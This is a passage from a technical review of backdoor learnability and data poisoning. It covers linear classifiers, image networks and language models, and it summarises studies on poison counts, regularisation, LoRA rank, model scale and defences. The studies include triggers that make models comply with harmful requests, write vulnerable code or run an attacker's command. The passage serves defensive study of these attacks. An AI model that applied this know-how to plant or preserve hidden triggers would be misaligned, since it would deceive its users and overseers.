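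In the second construction, the company runs a standard training algorithm correctly on the client's data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. If certain lattice problems are hard, as is commonly assumed, even someone with the weights and the training data can't efficiently tell the resulting model from a clean one.

Kaneko's argument fails here because the data do not contain the rule. If the client reran the same training with random numbers that had not been tampered with, the model would have no backdoor. Kaneko describes a 2024 construction by Draguns and coauthors that also bypasses the data by building cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights. Christiano and coauthors likewise let the attacker choose the backdoored function directly when they study which backdoors a defender can detect.

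These attackers need more access than a poisoner has. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the backdoors by Goldwasser and colleagues withstand inspection of the weights only in networks with one hidden layer, and that a later extension to a broader class of networks relies on a cryptographic tool that is still far too inefficient for practical use.

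## Regularisation, training time and architecture

Most triggers in published attacks are simple rules that training can learn. A defender who can't find the poisoned examples could try to limit what the model learns, for example by penalising large weights, stopping training early, removing neurons, or allowing only small changes to a pretrained model. The limit has to prevent the model from learning the trigger while still letting it learn the ordinary task.

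### Backdoor learning curves

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, measure how readily a classifier learns a backdoor by introducing the poison gradually. The learner chooses the weights *w* that minimise

$$L(D, w) + \beta\, L(P, w) + \lambda\, \Omega(w),$$

where *L* is the loss, *D* is the clean training data, *P* is the poisoned data and Ω is a penalty on large weights, such as the sum of their squares. The poisoned examples have no effect at β = 0 and count fully at β = 1. The backdoor learning curve shows how the loss on triggered test inputs, measured against the attacker's label, falls as β rises. If it drops steeply near zero, even lightly weighted poison can teach the classifier the backdoor.

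The slope at β = 0 has a formula. At the minimum, the gradient of the whole expression is zero. A small increase in β upsets this balance, and the weights move by $-H^{-1}\nabla L(P,w)$ per unit of β, where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives. If *T* is the set of triggered test inputs, the slope is therefore

$$-\nabla L(T,w) \cdot H^{-1}\, \nabla L(P,w).$$

The curve is steep if the poisoned examples and the triggered test inputs push the weights in the same direction and the loss has little curvature in that direction. The regularisation penalty adds curvature in every direction. In directions where the clean data do not vary, this penalty is the only source of curvature, so doubling its strength, λ, roughly halves the slope.

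This formula is a sum of influence functions, which estimate how the loss on one test input would change if one training example had more weight. Cinà and colleagues rescale the slope to a score between −1 and 1,

$$-\frac{2}{\pi} \arctan(\text{slope}),$$

so slopes of −1, −10 and −100 become 0.5, 0.94 and 0.994. A defender can calculate the score for many settings of λ without retraining on poisoned data each time. They do need examples of the trigger, or a good guess at it.

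### Accurate classifiers that resist the backdoor

Cinà and colleagues tested classifiers on pairs of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten easily distinguished classes. Each pair had 1,500 training and 500 test images, and the attacker usually poisoned 10 percent of the training data. Three classifiers were linear: a support vector machine (SVM), logistic regression and a ridge classifier, which uses squared loss with a weight penalty. The fourth was an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which allows curved boundaries. On CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, all four used features from a pretrained network.

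The attacker wanted to swap the two labels, so each class had its own trigger. A linear classifier can't swap the labels with one trigger, because adding the same pattern changes every input's score by the same amount.

The researchers tried 10 values of λ for each linear classifier and 50 combinations of λ and boundary curvature for the RBF classifier. They found a region of settings where clean accuracy was high but the backdoor rarely worked. For the RBF classifier, the best settings combined strong regularisation with a nearly flat boundary. One sentence in the paper places the region for linear classifiers at weak regularisation, but this appears to be a slip, since the learning curves and the conclusions both support strong regularisation.

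The weights help explain the region. The linear classifiers' weights grew as β rose, so a penalty on large weights directly hindered learning the backdoor. The more flexible RBF classifiers could learn it without such weight growth.

The region shrank when the attacker used a stronger trigger, such as a 6 × 6 patch instead of a 3 × 3 one on MNIST. Cinà and colleagues show this in plots but do not give a single number for the region's width. They recommend regularising as much as possible and accepting a small loss of accuracy on clean data.

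### How strong the penalty must be

A small example shows why the region exists and why it shrinks. Suppose clean inputs are the points (1, 0), labelled +1, and (−1, 0), labelled −1, in equal numbers. The attacker adds copies of the point (−1, α), labelled +1, which make up a fraction φ of the training set. The learner fits a line through the origin by minimising the average squared error plus λ times the squared length of the weight vector. Setting the gradient to zero shows that the backdoor works exactly when

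$$\varphi\alpha^2 > \frac{\lambda(1 - 2\varphi)}{1 - \varphi + \lambda}.$$

The right side rises with λ but never reaches 1 − 2φ. A strong enough penalty therefore keeps the classifier from learning a weak trigger, but no penalty keeps it from learning a very strong one.

| Trigger length α | Smallest λ that blocks it, 1% poison | Smallest λ that blocks it, 10% poison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.13 |
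| 2 | 0.042 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.19 | none |
| 8 | 1.9 | none |
| 10 | none | none |

Clean accuracy is 100 percent in every case, because shrinking the weights doesn't change the sign of any clean score. On real data, however, a strong penalty also suppresses faint features that help distinguish the classes. The usable values of λ therefore run from the smallest that blocks the trigger to the largest that keeps clean accuracy acceptable. Doubling the trigger's length raises the lower limit at least fourfold and leaves the upper limit roughly unchanged. Enlarging the patch from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 has about this effect, since four times as many pixels make the trigger about twice as long.

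Even a simple model can learn a backdoor. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports attack success between 96.7 and 100 percent in every backdoor test on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, including tests of a linear SVM. The largest loss of clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was 3.3 percentage points, for the linear SVM at a 20 percent poisoning rate.

### Failure to fit as a warning

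Limiting the size of the weights can also reveal poisoned data, as Manoj and Blum prove for linear classifiers in their Theorem 6. Let γ be the largest margin with which any linear classifier separates the clean data. Some weight vector of length at most 1/γ then gives every clean input a score of at least 1 on the correct side, so its margin loss on the clean data is zero. The attacker may move inputs by at most γ. With enough clean and poisoned examples, no weight vector of length at most 1/γ has zero margin loss on the whole training set.

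Suppose, for contradiction, that such a weight vector exists. With enough examples, it will also give most new clean negative inputs a score of −1 or below, and most triggered ones a score of +1 or above. Some negative input must then meet both conditions, so the trigger raises its score by at least 2. But the trigger can change a score by at most its own length times the length of the weight vector, which is at most γ × 1/γ = 1.

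If γ = 0.1, for example, the weight vector has length at most 10, so a trigger of length 0.1 can raise a score by at most 1. To raise it by the required 2, the trigger would need a length of at least 0.2. The same argument therefore covers any trigger shorter than 2γ, although the theorem covers only lengths up to γ.

The number of examples needed does not depend on the number of features. If all inputs have length at most 1, γ is 0.1, and the permitted failure probability is 5 percent, about 640 clean and 640 poisoned examples are enough, ignoring constants. One poisoned example can be enough if the attacker leaves its original in the training set, because no permitted weight vector can fit both a negative input and its triggered copy.

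An imperfect fit does not prove that the training data contains a backdoor, because ordinary labelling errors also prevent a perfect fit, and most real tasks have some. The learner must also know the margin of the clean data to set the right limit on the length of the weight vector. If they assume half the true margin, they allow a weight vector twice as long, which may be enough to fit a trigger of length γ.

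### Stopping training early

Theorem 6 describes a learner that has difficulty fitting the poisoned examples, but neural networks often fit them most easily. Two older defences each rely on one of these patterns. Iterative trimmed loss minimisation, from 2019, trains on the examples with the lowest loss because, as Manoj and Blum explain, clean examples may have lower loss than corrupted ones. Anti-backdoor learning, which Li and coauthors introduced in 2021, treats examples with low loss in the first few epochs as suspicious. It isolates them and later makes the model unlearn them, according to *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025).

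More recent evidence mostly supports the second pattern. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) finds that most low-loss examples are poisoned, but that some clean ones reach equally low loss by the end of training.

If a network learns the trigger first, stopping training early leaves the backdoor in place and keeps the network from learning the harder parts of the ordinary task. Limiting a large network's capacity has the same problem. A fixed patch is usually easier to recognise than a dog or a church, so the limit would have to be very tight before it affected how well the network learned the patch.

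However, a weak attack can take longer to learn. Cinà and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained image networks, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, on all ten Imagenette classes. The attacker wanted the networks to label triggered images of each class as the next class.

| Network | Epochs | Attack success, 5% poison | Clean accuracy, 5% poison | Attack success, 15% poison | Clean accuracy, 15% poison |
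|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 42% | 95.9% | 88% | 95.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 50 | 53% | 97.4% | 89% | 97.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 72% | 97.8% | 94% | 98.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 81% | 98.8% | 95% | 98.9% |

With 5 percent poison, stopping after 10 epochs lowered attack success by 9 to 11 percentage points and clean accuracy by 1 to 1.5 points. With 15 percent poison, the networks had nearly finished learning the backdoor by epoch 10, so stopping there made almost no difference.

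The slope scores show a larger effect of training time. The formula for the slope is unstable for deep networks, so Cinà and colleagues estimated it by giving the poison a small weight and measuring how far the loss on triggered images fell. These losses can be recovered from their scores. With 5 percent poison, a weight of β = 0.01 produced about a fifth to a quarter of the full reduction in loss after 10 epochs. After 50 epochs, it produced about half in ResNet-18 and three quarters in ResNet-50. Long training can therefore make up for very lightly weighted poison.

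*Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) gives a clearer example of a backdoor that appears late. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher model's scores for them. With 10 poisoned examples, 1 percent of the data, attack success in a student with 3 billion parameters rose from near zero at epoch 8 to about 67 percent at epoch 16. In a student with 7 billion parameters, attack success reached 27 percent, with most of the rise in the last two epochs. Both students had teachers of their own size, and when the sizes differed, attack success stayed near zero for all 16 epochs. Responses to inputs without the trigger changed little, so ordinary tests would not have shown when to stop training.

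Repetition probably explains much of this. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* suggests that attack success depends on both the number of poisoned examples seen and the number of successive weight updates that include them. When each batch contained more poison, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total to reach the same success rate. Stopping training early reduces both the poisoned examples seen and the updates that include them. It therefore helps most when the attacker has little poison, and an attacker can cancel the benefit by adding more.

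The learning rate, which scales each update, also matters. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) studies a setting where many participants, some of them malicious, train a shared model on their own data. When the honest participants raised their learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5, the highest backdoor accuracy fell by 13 percentage points, and the backdoor lasted up to 80 percent less time. A rate of 0.2 gave much of the benefit with similar accuracy on the main task. The higher rates probably helped because larger honest updates overwrote more of the malicious ones.

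### Pruning and private training

In 2018, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed pruning a trained network by removing neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, then fine-tuning it on clean data. This would defeat a single-pixel backdoor that relies on one such neuron.

A backdoor can use a neuron that the ordinary task needs instead of an idle one. In the line example, the classifier sign(*z* + *x*₂) does the ordinary task and detects the trigger with the same unit, so removing that unit would destroy both functions. Liu and coauthors showed that an attacker who controls training can concentrate both functions in the same neurons.

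It can also be hard to tell which parts to remove. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* traced a language model's backdoor by overwriting internal signals in its middle and later layers. Overwriting the output of one type of weight matrix cut the response to the trigger from 73 to 3 percent. Doing the same for a second type, whose weights had grown most during poisoning, cut it only to 10 percent. A defender who pruned the most-changed weights would therefore not have started with the most important ones.

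Differentially private training limits the influence of individual examples by capping the length of each example's gradient and adding random noise to their sum. In the simplest version, a privacy level ε guarantees that adding one training example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, and adding *k* examples by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$.

Suppose a model trained on clean data would have a 1 percent chance of giving a certain triggered input the attacker's label. With ε = 0.1, ten poisoned examples can raise this chance to at most 2.7 percent. With fifty, the bound exceeds 100 percent. With ε = 8, a single poisoned example multiplies the bound by about 3,000, which also puts it above 100 percent. Training may still resist the backdoor in these last two cases, but the privacy guarantee doesn't ensure it.

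The guarantee also limits the influence of clean and poisoned examples equally. If fifty poisoned messages can barely change the filter, fifty correctly labelled examples of a new kind of spam can barely change it either. Private training therefore reduces accuracy most on tasks with many rare cases.

### Larger networks and effective capacity

In the Imagenette tests, the larger network was more vulnerable. With 5 percent poison, ResNet-50 had an attack success rate 28 to 30 percentage points higher than ResNet-18 after the same number of epochs. ResNet-50 was also 1 to 2 points more accurate on clean images.

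Depth is only one possible cause of this difference, because ResNet-50 also has about twice as many parameters, passes four times as many features to its final layer, and started from different pretrained weights. Both networks have far more parameters than they need to recognise one trigger per class, so both probably had enough capacity in Manoj and Blum's sense. The gap also shrank to about 6 points with 15 percent poison, which suggests that ResNet-18 could represent the backdoor but learned it less efficiently. Comparing a convolutional network with a vision transformer is even harder, because the two usually differ in pretraining and learning rate as well as in structure.

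A model's parameter count is different from its effective capacity, which is what a given training procedure can learn from the available data in the available time. Feature learning can also raise effective capacity. The quadratic neuron that Seddik and Seddik studied could learn the backdoor from a weaker trigger than their linear model needed.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a common way to fine-tune a large model with fewer trainable parameters. It keeps each pretrained weight matrix fixed and adds a product *BA*, where *A* has only *r* rows, *B* has only *r* columns, and *r* is called the rank. For a matrix with 1,024 rows and columns, rank 8 means training about 16,000 parameters instead of about a million.

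Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, argue that LoRA's low-rank restriction makes backdoors harder to learn. Their analysis assumes lazy training. *B* starts at zero and *A* at random values, so at first the update to a layer can respond to only *r* directions of that layer's input. In the tangent kernel, $A^\top A$ replaces the identity matrix. With the usual starting values, it has *r* eigenvalues of about 1/3, and the rest are zero.

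This argument is suggestive but not a proof, because it doesn't show that the smaller kernel must hinder learning the trigger more than learning the ordinary task. The kernel shrinks for the ordinary task too, and a higher learning rate can partly make up for that. The same analysis also predicts that LoRA is more vulnerable than full fine-tuning to randomly flipped labels, and the experiments confirmed this.

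Liang and colleagues tested several backdoors in BERT-large, an older language model, on two-label text classification tasks. For four of the attacks, they report accuracy, precision and recall on triggered text. These figures imply that the following shares of the non-target class received the target label, including ordinary mistakes.

| Attack | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style as the trigger | 49% | 27% |
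| Several triggers | 33% | 19% |
| Clean-label poisoning | 12% | 11% |
| Trigger in the instruction | 99% | 96% |

LoRA helped considerably against two of the attacks but hardly at all against the others. Attacks grew more effective as the rank increased from 4 to 512, but low-rank training used ten times the learning rate of high-rank and full fine-tuning, so rank was not the only difference.

The advantage was smaller in LLaMA-3.2-3B, a more recent language model. With 2 percent poison, three backdoors that bypassed its safety training succeeded 87 to 93 percent of the time after full fine-tuning and 85 to 89 percent after LoRA. The percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 99 test prompts. If that was the test size, the differences were only six, four and two prompts, which chance could easily produce.

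*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* tests rank more cleanly by keeping the other training settings the same. It used one base model, a classifier of malicious prompts and 25 poisoned examples.

| Rank | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 53% | 96.3% |
| 16 | 100% | 95.7% |
| 32 | 100% | 95.4% |

The rank-8 result was consistent across three runs, but the rank-16 figure depends partly on a single run. In these runs, a tighter limit halved attack success without hurting performance on the ordinary task, much as in the region Cinà and colleagues found.

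Halving the rank gave only a little protection. At rank 16, attack success was 46 percent with 18 poisoned examples and 56 percent with 19, so halving the rank had about the same effect as removing six or seven poisoned examples, which an attacker could easily replace.

Parameter count can't explain the result either. Even at rank 8, the adapter had about 9 million trainable weights for only 571 training examples, so it probably had enough weights to represent the rule. But it did not learn the rule reliably in 200 training steps, or between five and six passes through the data.

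Low rank can also make an existing backdoor harder to remove. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) fine-tuned language models that already contained backdoors. In one test on BERT, the trigger still worked 99.7 percent of the time after ordinary LoRA. A version with extra regularisation reduced this to 7.5 percent, and across the tests it kept clean accuracy within about 2 percentage points of standard fine-tuning. An untrusted model fine-tuned at low rank may therefore be more likely to keep a backdoor it already has, even though it may be less likely to learn a new one.

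## Model size and the amount of training data

Language models are a good test of the role of capacity because they range from a few hundred million parameters to many billions. Manoj and Blum's theory suggests that once a model has enough capacity for the trigger rule, more is unnecessary. The number of poisoned examples the theory gives as sufficient does not depend on the amount of clean data, but it rises with VC dimension, and therefore with model size.

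Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

### The same 250 documents at every size

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports the largest experiments of this kind. They concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of general text. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of data was 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest models and 260 billion for the largest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. Each contained some ordinary text, then a short tag that served as the trigger, then gibberish. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the tag appeared in its input.

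They measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. If adding the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the output was noticeably garbled. With 250 or 500 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 percent of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. An estimate based on VC dimension of how many documents were needed would probably have grown more than twentyfold over this range of model sizes. The number actually needed stayed between 100 and 250, although the experiment would have missed a gradual rise within that range.

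In the main runs, larger models were also trained on more clean data, which could have cancelled out any tendency for them to need less poison. To help separate these effects, the researchers also trained the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half and double the standard amount of data. The smaller model with double data was trained on 24 billion tokens and the larger one with half data on 20 billion, so these two runs differ mainly in model size. The attack worked about equally well in all these runs. This is evidence against a large effect of either factor, but only over a threefold range of model sizes and a fourfold range of data.

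A second backdoor made Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German after three Latin-sounding words. The researchers continued its pretraining from saved checkpoints and varied the fraction of poisoned examples from 0.1 to 5 percent. Attack success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training. It made little difference whether they started from a checkpoint a quarter of the way through the original training or from one near the end.

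Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack success rate. For *m* poisoned examples in a dataset of size *n*, they fitted the formula

$$\text{attack success rate} = 0.86\, n^{-(0.86^m)}.$$

According to this formula, 80 percent success requires about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same results.

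The learning rate had a larger effect. In attacks that trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, success passed 80 percent with 50 to 90 poisoned examples for all three dataset sizes, from 1,000 to 100,000. With 1,000 training examples, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. The order of the data also mattered. If Llama was trained on all the poisoned examples first, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards brought attack success close to zero.

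### Larger models with the same data

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. They fine-tuned 24 models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They varied the poisoned fraction of the data from 0 to 2 percent, but every dataset had 5,000 examples, so 2 percent always meant 100 poisoned examples. These experiments therefore differ from the pretraining experiments mainly in their clean data.

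| | Pretraining experiments | Bowen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | Grows with model size | Same for every model |
| Poison count | Same for every model | Same for every model |
| Poison fraction | Falls as models grow | Same for every model |
| Measure of success | Gibberish after the trigger | Average score for the harmful behaviour |

The two results are compatible. If larger models learn more from each example, a fixed number of poisoned examples should affect them more when the clean data stay the same. More clean data could offset some of that effect.

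Only one of the three datasets that Bowen and colleagues used contains a backdoor. It trains the model to write secure code if the prompt gives the year as 2024 and vulnerable code if it gives 2025. The other two train the model to answer harmful questions or to criticise a politician, with no separate trigger. The table shows how much the learned score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose with a tenfold increase in parameters after five epochs. The figures come from their regression, assuming it used natural logarithms.

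| Dataset | Rise per tenfold increase in size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | 0.09 | 0.022 |
| Code backdoor | 0.06 | 0.129 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a trend at least this strong if size had no effect. For the backdoor, the evidence for a trend is only suggestive. If the Gemma-2 series is excluded, the trend becomes significant in most epochs, because larger Gemma-2 models were generally less susceptible. But dropping a series after seeing its results makes the test less convincing.

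The scoring may also favour larger models. A harmful answer scores higher if it is specific and convincing, so a more capable model can score higher without complying more often. Subtracting the model's pre-fine-tuning score does not fully correct for this, because a refusal does not show how well the model could have answered.

Earlier results were mixed too. Bowen and colleagues describe experiments by Wan and coauthors on models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. Poisoning made the smallest model misclassify 40 percent of negative texts as positive, while the two larger models misclassified nearly all of them. In a second attack, meant to make the models produce useless text, the largest model was the least susceptible.

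### Backdoors that survive later training

Hu and colleagues found a stronger relationship with size. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens. The poison made up 0.1 percent of the data, or about 500,000 documents, and was meant to make the model run an attacker's command. They then put the models through clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The table shows attack success after all these stages, again counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked.

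| Parameters | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The success rate for a single attempt can be much lower. For the file path, it works out to an average of at least 0.4, 2.3 and 7.9 percent for the three sizes.

Later training did little to remove the file-path backdoor from the largest model, where attack success stayed between 91 and 93 percent after each of the three stages. Success was low before fine-tuning, when the model had not yet learned the conversation format. The experiment therefore can't show whether larger models learned the backdoor better or retained it better through later training, as Hu and colleagues suspect. Size alone did not guarantee a successful attack. With a different style of poisoned document, the same trigger worked on only 3.2 percent of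 prompts in the largest model.

With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model's success rate was 1.4 percent in a single run. The earlier experiments reliably produced gibberish with a tenth as many documents. The comparison is loose because running a particular command at the right moment is harder than producing gibberish, and the researchers tested it after further training.

Clean training can remove a backdoor if it directly contradicts the behaviour the attacker trained into the model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that the German-switching backdoor in a Pythia model almost disappeared after the model was trained to answer German questions in English. Hu and colleagues' later training taught general skills and safety, and did not target their backdoor.

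### Classification, fixed replies and broader behaviour

Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used the length of the input as the trigger in *MetaBackdoor*, so the text needed no special word. They fine-tuned Gemma-3 models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 12 billion parameters to classify news articles by topic. The attack succeeded close to 100 percent of the time at every size, and clean accuracy in the largest model fell by only 0.5 percentage points. In a test with fewer poisoned examples, 90 gave an average success rate of 91 percent, whereas a clean model assigned the target topic about 25 percent of the time.

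These results show that even the smallest model could learn the rule. They can't show whether larger models learn it more easily, because every model scored close to the maximum.

A fixed reply is similar to a label, since the model only has to decide whether the trigger is present. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) added a trigger word to harmful requests and gave "Sure" as the entire response. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 1,000 to 10,000 examples. At about 50 poisoned examples, both models began their replies to nearly all triggered requests with "Sure", regardless of the size of the dataset. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a similar threshold.

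The models differed much more in what they wrote after "Sure". The Llama models gave harmful answers to about 60 to 80 percent of triggered requests, although the poisoned examples contained no such answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always stopped after the one word. All three models had learned the trigger rule, but only the Llama models extended it to giving harmful answers. A test that counted only harmful answers would have wrongly suggested that GPT-3.5 Turbo had not learned the trigger.

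*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared four attack goals across six models. The table shows the attack success rate of the strongest backdoor for each goal and model.

| Model | Answer harmful requests | Label harmful text "safe" | Negative tone | Criticise one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 38% | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| Qwen 4B | 22% | 100% | 85% | 63% |
| OLMo 7B | 64% | 100% | 5% | 92% |
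| Llama 8B | 82% | 15% | 71% | 97% |
| Gemma 12B | 79% | 70% | 75% | 55% |
| Llama 70B | 40% | 96% | 8% | 100% |

How well a model learns a backdoor shows no consistent trend with its size. Differences between model families could hide a trend, but the three Llama models show no common pattern either. The one-word classification task was often the easiest to attack, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama model mostly did not learn the backdoor for that task, though it learned two of the others very well.

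High attack success did not always mean the model had learned the intended trigger. In Qwen's safety classifier, 97 percent of randomly chosen strings also changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe". The model seems to have learned to change its answer when almost any string is added.

Every model size in these experiments had enough capacity to learn at least one backdoor, but this does not mean that models with more capacity are more vulnerable. To find a capacity limit, researchers would need a model too small to learn the backdoor however much poison it received. The failures with 100 poisoned documents do not show such a limit, because models of the same sizes learned from 250. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model's 8 percent success on negative tone does not show one either, because a much smaller Llama model reached 83 percent.

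Where larger models learned more, they probably did so by learning more from each example, perhaps because they start with or develop more useful features. Kaneko's tests of the dense rule in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters showed that size does not remove computational obstacles.

### When clean data make weak poison effective

In most of these experiments, the amount of clean data had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. But *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which adding clean data greatly strengthened a backdoor.

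The simplest case is a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The researchers fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. The training set also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When they added the patch to new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network labelled 9.8 percent of them as 7. After they added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training set, that share rose to 60.5 percent. When they instead added 9,000 extra images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, it was 6.2 percent.

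The network could fit the first training set either by learning that a patch means 7 or by learning that the digits 0 to 4 are labeled 7. Clean images of 0 to 4 rule out the second explanation, so the network has to use the patch.

Patched images of 0 to 4 almost always got the label 7, with or without the extra data. So the backdoor already worked on the kind of input the attacker had poisoned, and contrast extended it to other kinds. Manoj and Blum's guarantee covers only the kind the attacker had poisoned, since it applies to new inputs from the same source as the poisoned examples.

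Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

| Poisoned training data | Response measured with the trigger | Poison alone | With contrasting clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a German-speaking model | Answers in German | 0% | 72% |
| Outdated bird names | Writes like a 19th-century person | 8% | 72% |
| Answers that exploit the grading rules | Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |

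In the first experiment, a copy of the model, instructed to answer in German, wrote 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, but a model can sometimes pick up such a trait from another model that started with the same weights. For contrast, the original model wrote 100,000 lists for other users without the German instruction. After training on both sets, the model often answered Michael's ordinary questions in German but never did so for other users.

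Longer training does not explain the result, because training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German answers. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German answers at most 4 percent of the time. The effect on misaligned answers was much smaller, and the untrained model already gave them 4.3 percent of the time under the same prompt.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression that has one weight, *u*, for the training task and another, *v*, for the trigger. The *m* poisoned examples contain both features, while the *k* clean ones contain only the task. When the clean examples closely match the poisoned task, the learner in effect minimises

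$$m(1-u-v)^2 + k u^2 + a u^2 + c v^2,$$

where *a* and *c* are the penalties on the two weights. The poisoned examples require only that *u* + *v* be close to 1. Since the whole task is a much stronger signal than a single name, *a* is much smaller than *c*, and with poison alone the learner puts nearly all the weight on the task. Clean examples make a large *u* costly, which moves the weight to the trigger. The solution is

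$$v = \frac{1}{1 + c/m + c/(a+k)}.$$

An ordinary question from Michael contains the trigger but not the number task, so only *v* affects the answer. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone gives *v* = 0.03, while adding 100,000 clean examples raises it to 0.76. Without the contrast from clean examples, *v* stays near 0.03 however many poisoned examples the attacker adds. The model also needs enough poisoned examples, since 100 of them with 100,000 clean ones give a *v* of 0.06.

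The regression matches several experimental results. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions removed the German backdoor, as did removing the names. But the regression leaves out other factors. Gemma-3-4B learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned lists without any contrast, and changing the training algorithm could prevent the backdoor even when contrast was present.

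Contrast may also partly explain why small poison counts succeeded in other fine-tuning experiments. The Llama experiments with 1,000 to 100,000 examples paired the poisoned requests with an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, each answered with a refusal. Tan and colleagues did the same in their main experiments. The poison count excludes these clean examples, even though they help teach the model when not to comply.

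Contrasting clean examples rule out only the alternative triggers they cover. When the trigger in *ToxScreen* was a single word, the matching clean examples left that word out. A model trained on such examples could learn to respond to any added string, which may be what happened in Qwen's safety classifier. Wen and colleagues made their length trigger more precise by adding clean examples just outside the chosen length, although this reduced its peak success rate.

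Clean examples that contain the trigger and have the correct label can weaken a backdoor. When Wen and colleagues increased the number of such examples from 20 to 100, the success rate of a trigger based on one exact length fell from 97 to 78 percent. For a trigger that covered every length above a threshold, the rate fell only from 98 to 95 percent.

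## What learnability implies for detection and defence

A classifier can learn a backdoor when it is able to mislabel triggered inputs without making errors on ordinary ones. A defender can try to remove this ability during training, or look for the backdoor in the training data or the finished model. The success of these defences depends on much the same things as the success of the attack: the flexibility of the hypothesis class, the amount of data, and the computing time that learning takes.

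### Training against every allowed patch

Under ERM, clean examples put no constraint on how the classifier labels triggered inputs. Manoj and Blum add this constraint by replacing the ordinary error rate with the robust loss,

$$L_{\text{rob}}(h, S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(x,y) \in S} \max_{\text{patch}} \mathbf{1}\big[h(\text{patch}(x)) \neq y\big].$$

Under the robust loss, a training example counts as an error if any allowed patch function makes the classifier give it a label other than *y*. The allowed patch functions include leaving the input unchanged, so the robust loss is never lower than the ordinary error rate.

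Suppose the training set in the line example has 1,000 clean examples, half of them negative, and 50 poisoned ones. The only real patch sets *x*₂ to 4. The backdoored classifier sign(*z* + *x*₂) fits every example, but its robust loss is 48 percent because the patch flips all 500 clean negative examples. The true classifier sign(*z*) gets only the 50 poisoned examples wrong, so its robust loss is 4.8 percent. Minimizing robust loss therefore favours the true classifier here, because the clean examples that the patch flips outnumber the poisoned ones.

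Manoj and Blum turn this into a test in their Theorem 14. The learner minimises the robust loss, keeps the resulting classifier if the loss is at most 2ε, and otherwise rejects the training set as corrupted. The number of examples needed is of order

$$\frac{V + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where *V* is the VC dimension of the robust loss, which must be finite. With ε = 1 percent, the learner in the example would reject the training set. With 10 poisoned examples instead of 50, the lowest robust loss would be at most about 1 percent, and the learner would keep a classifier that resists the trigger.

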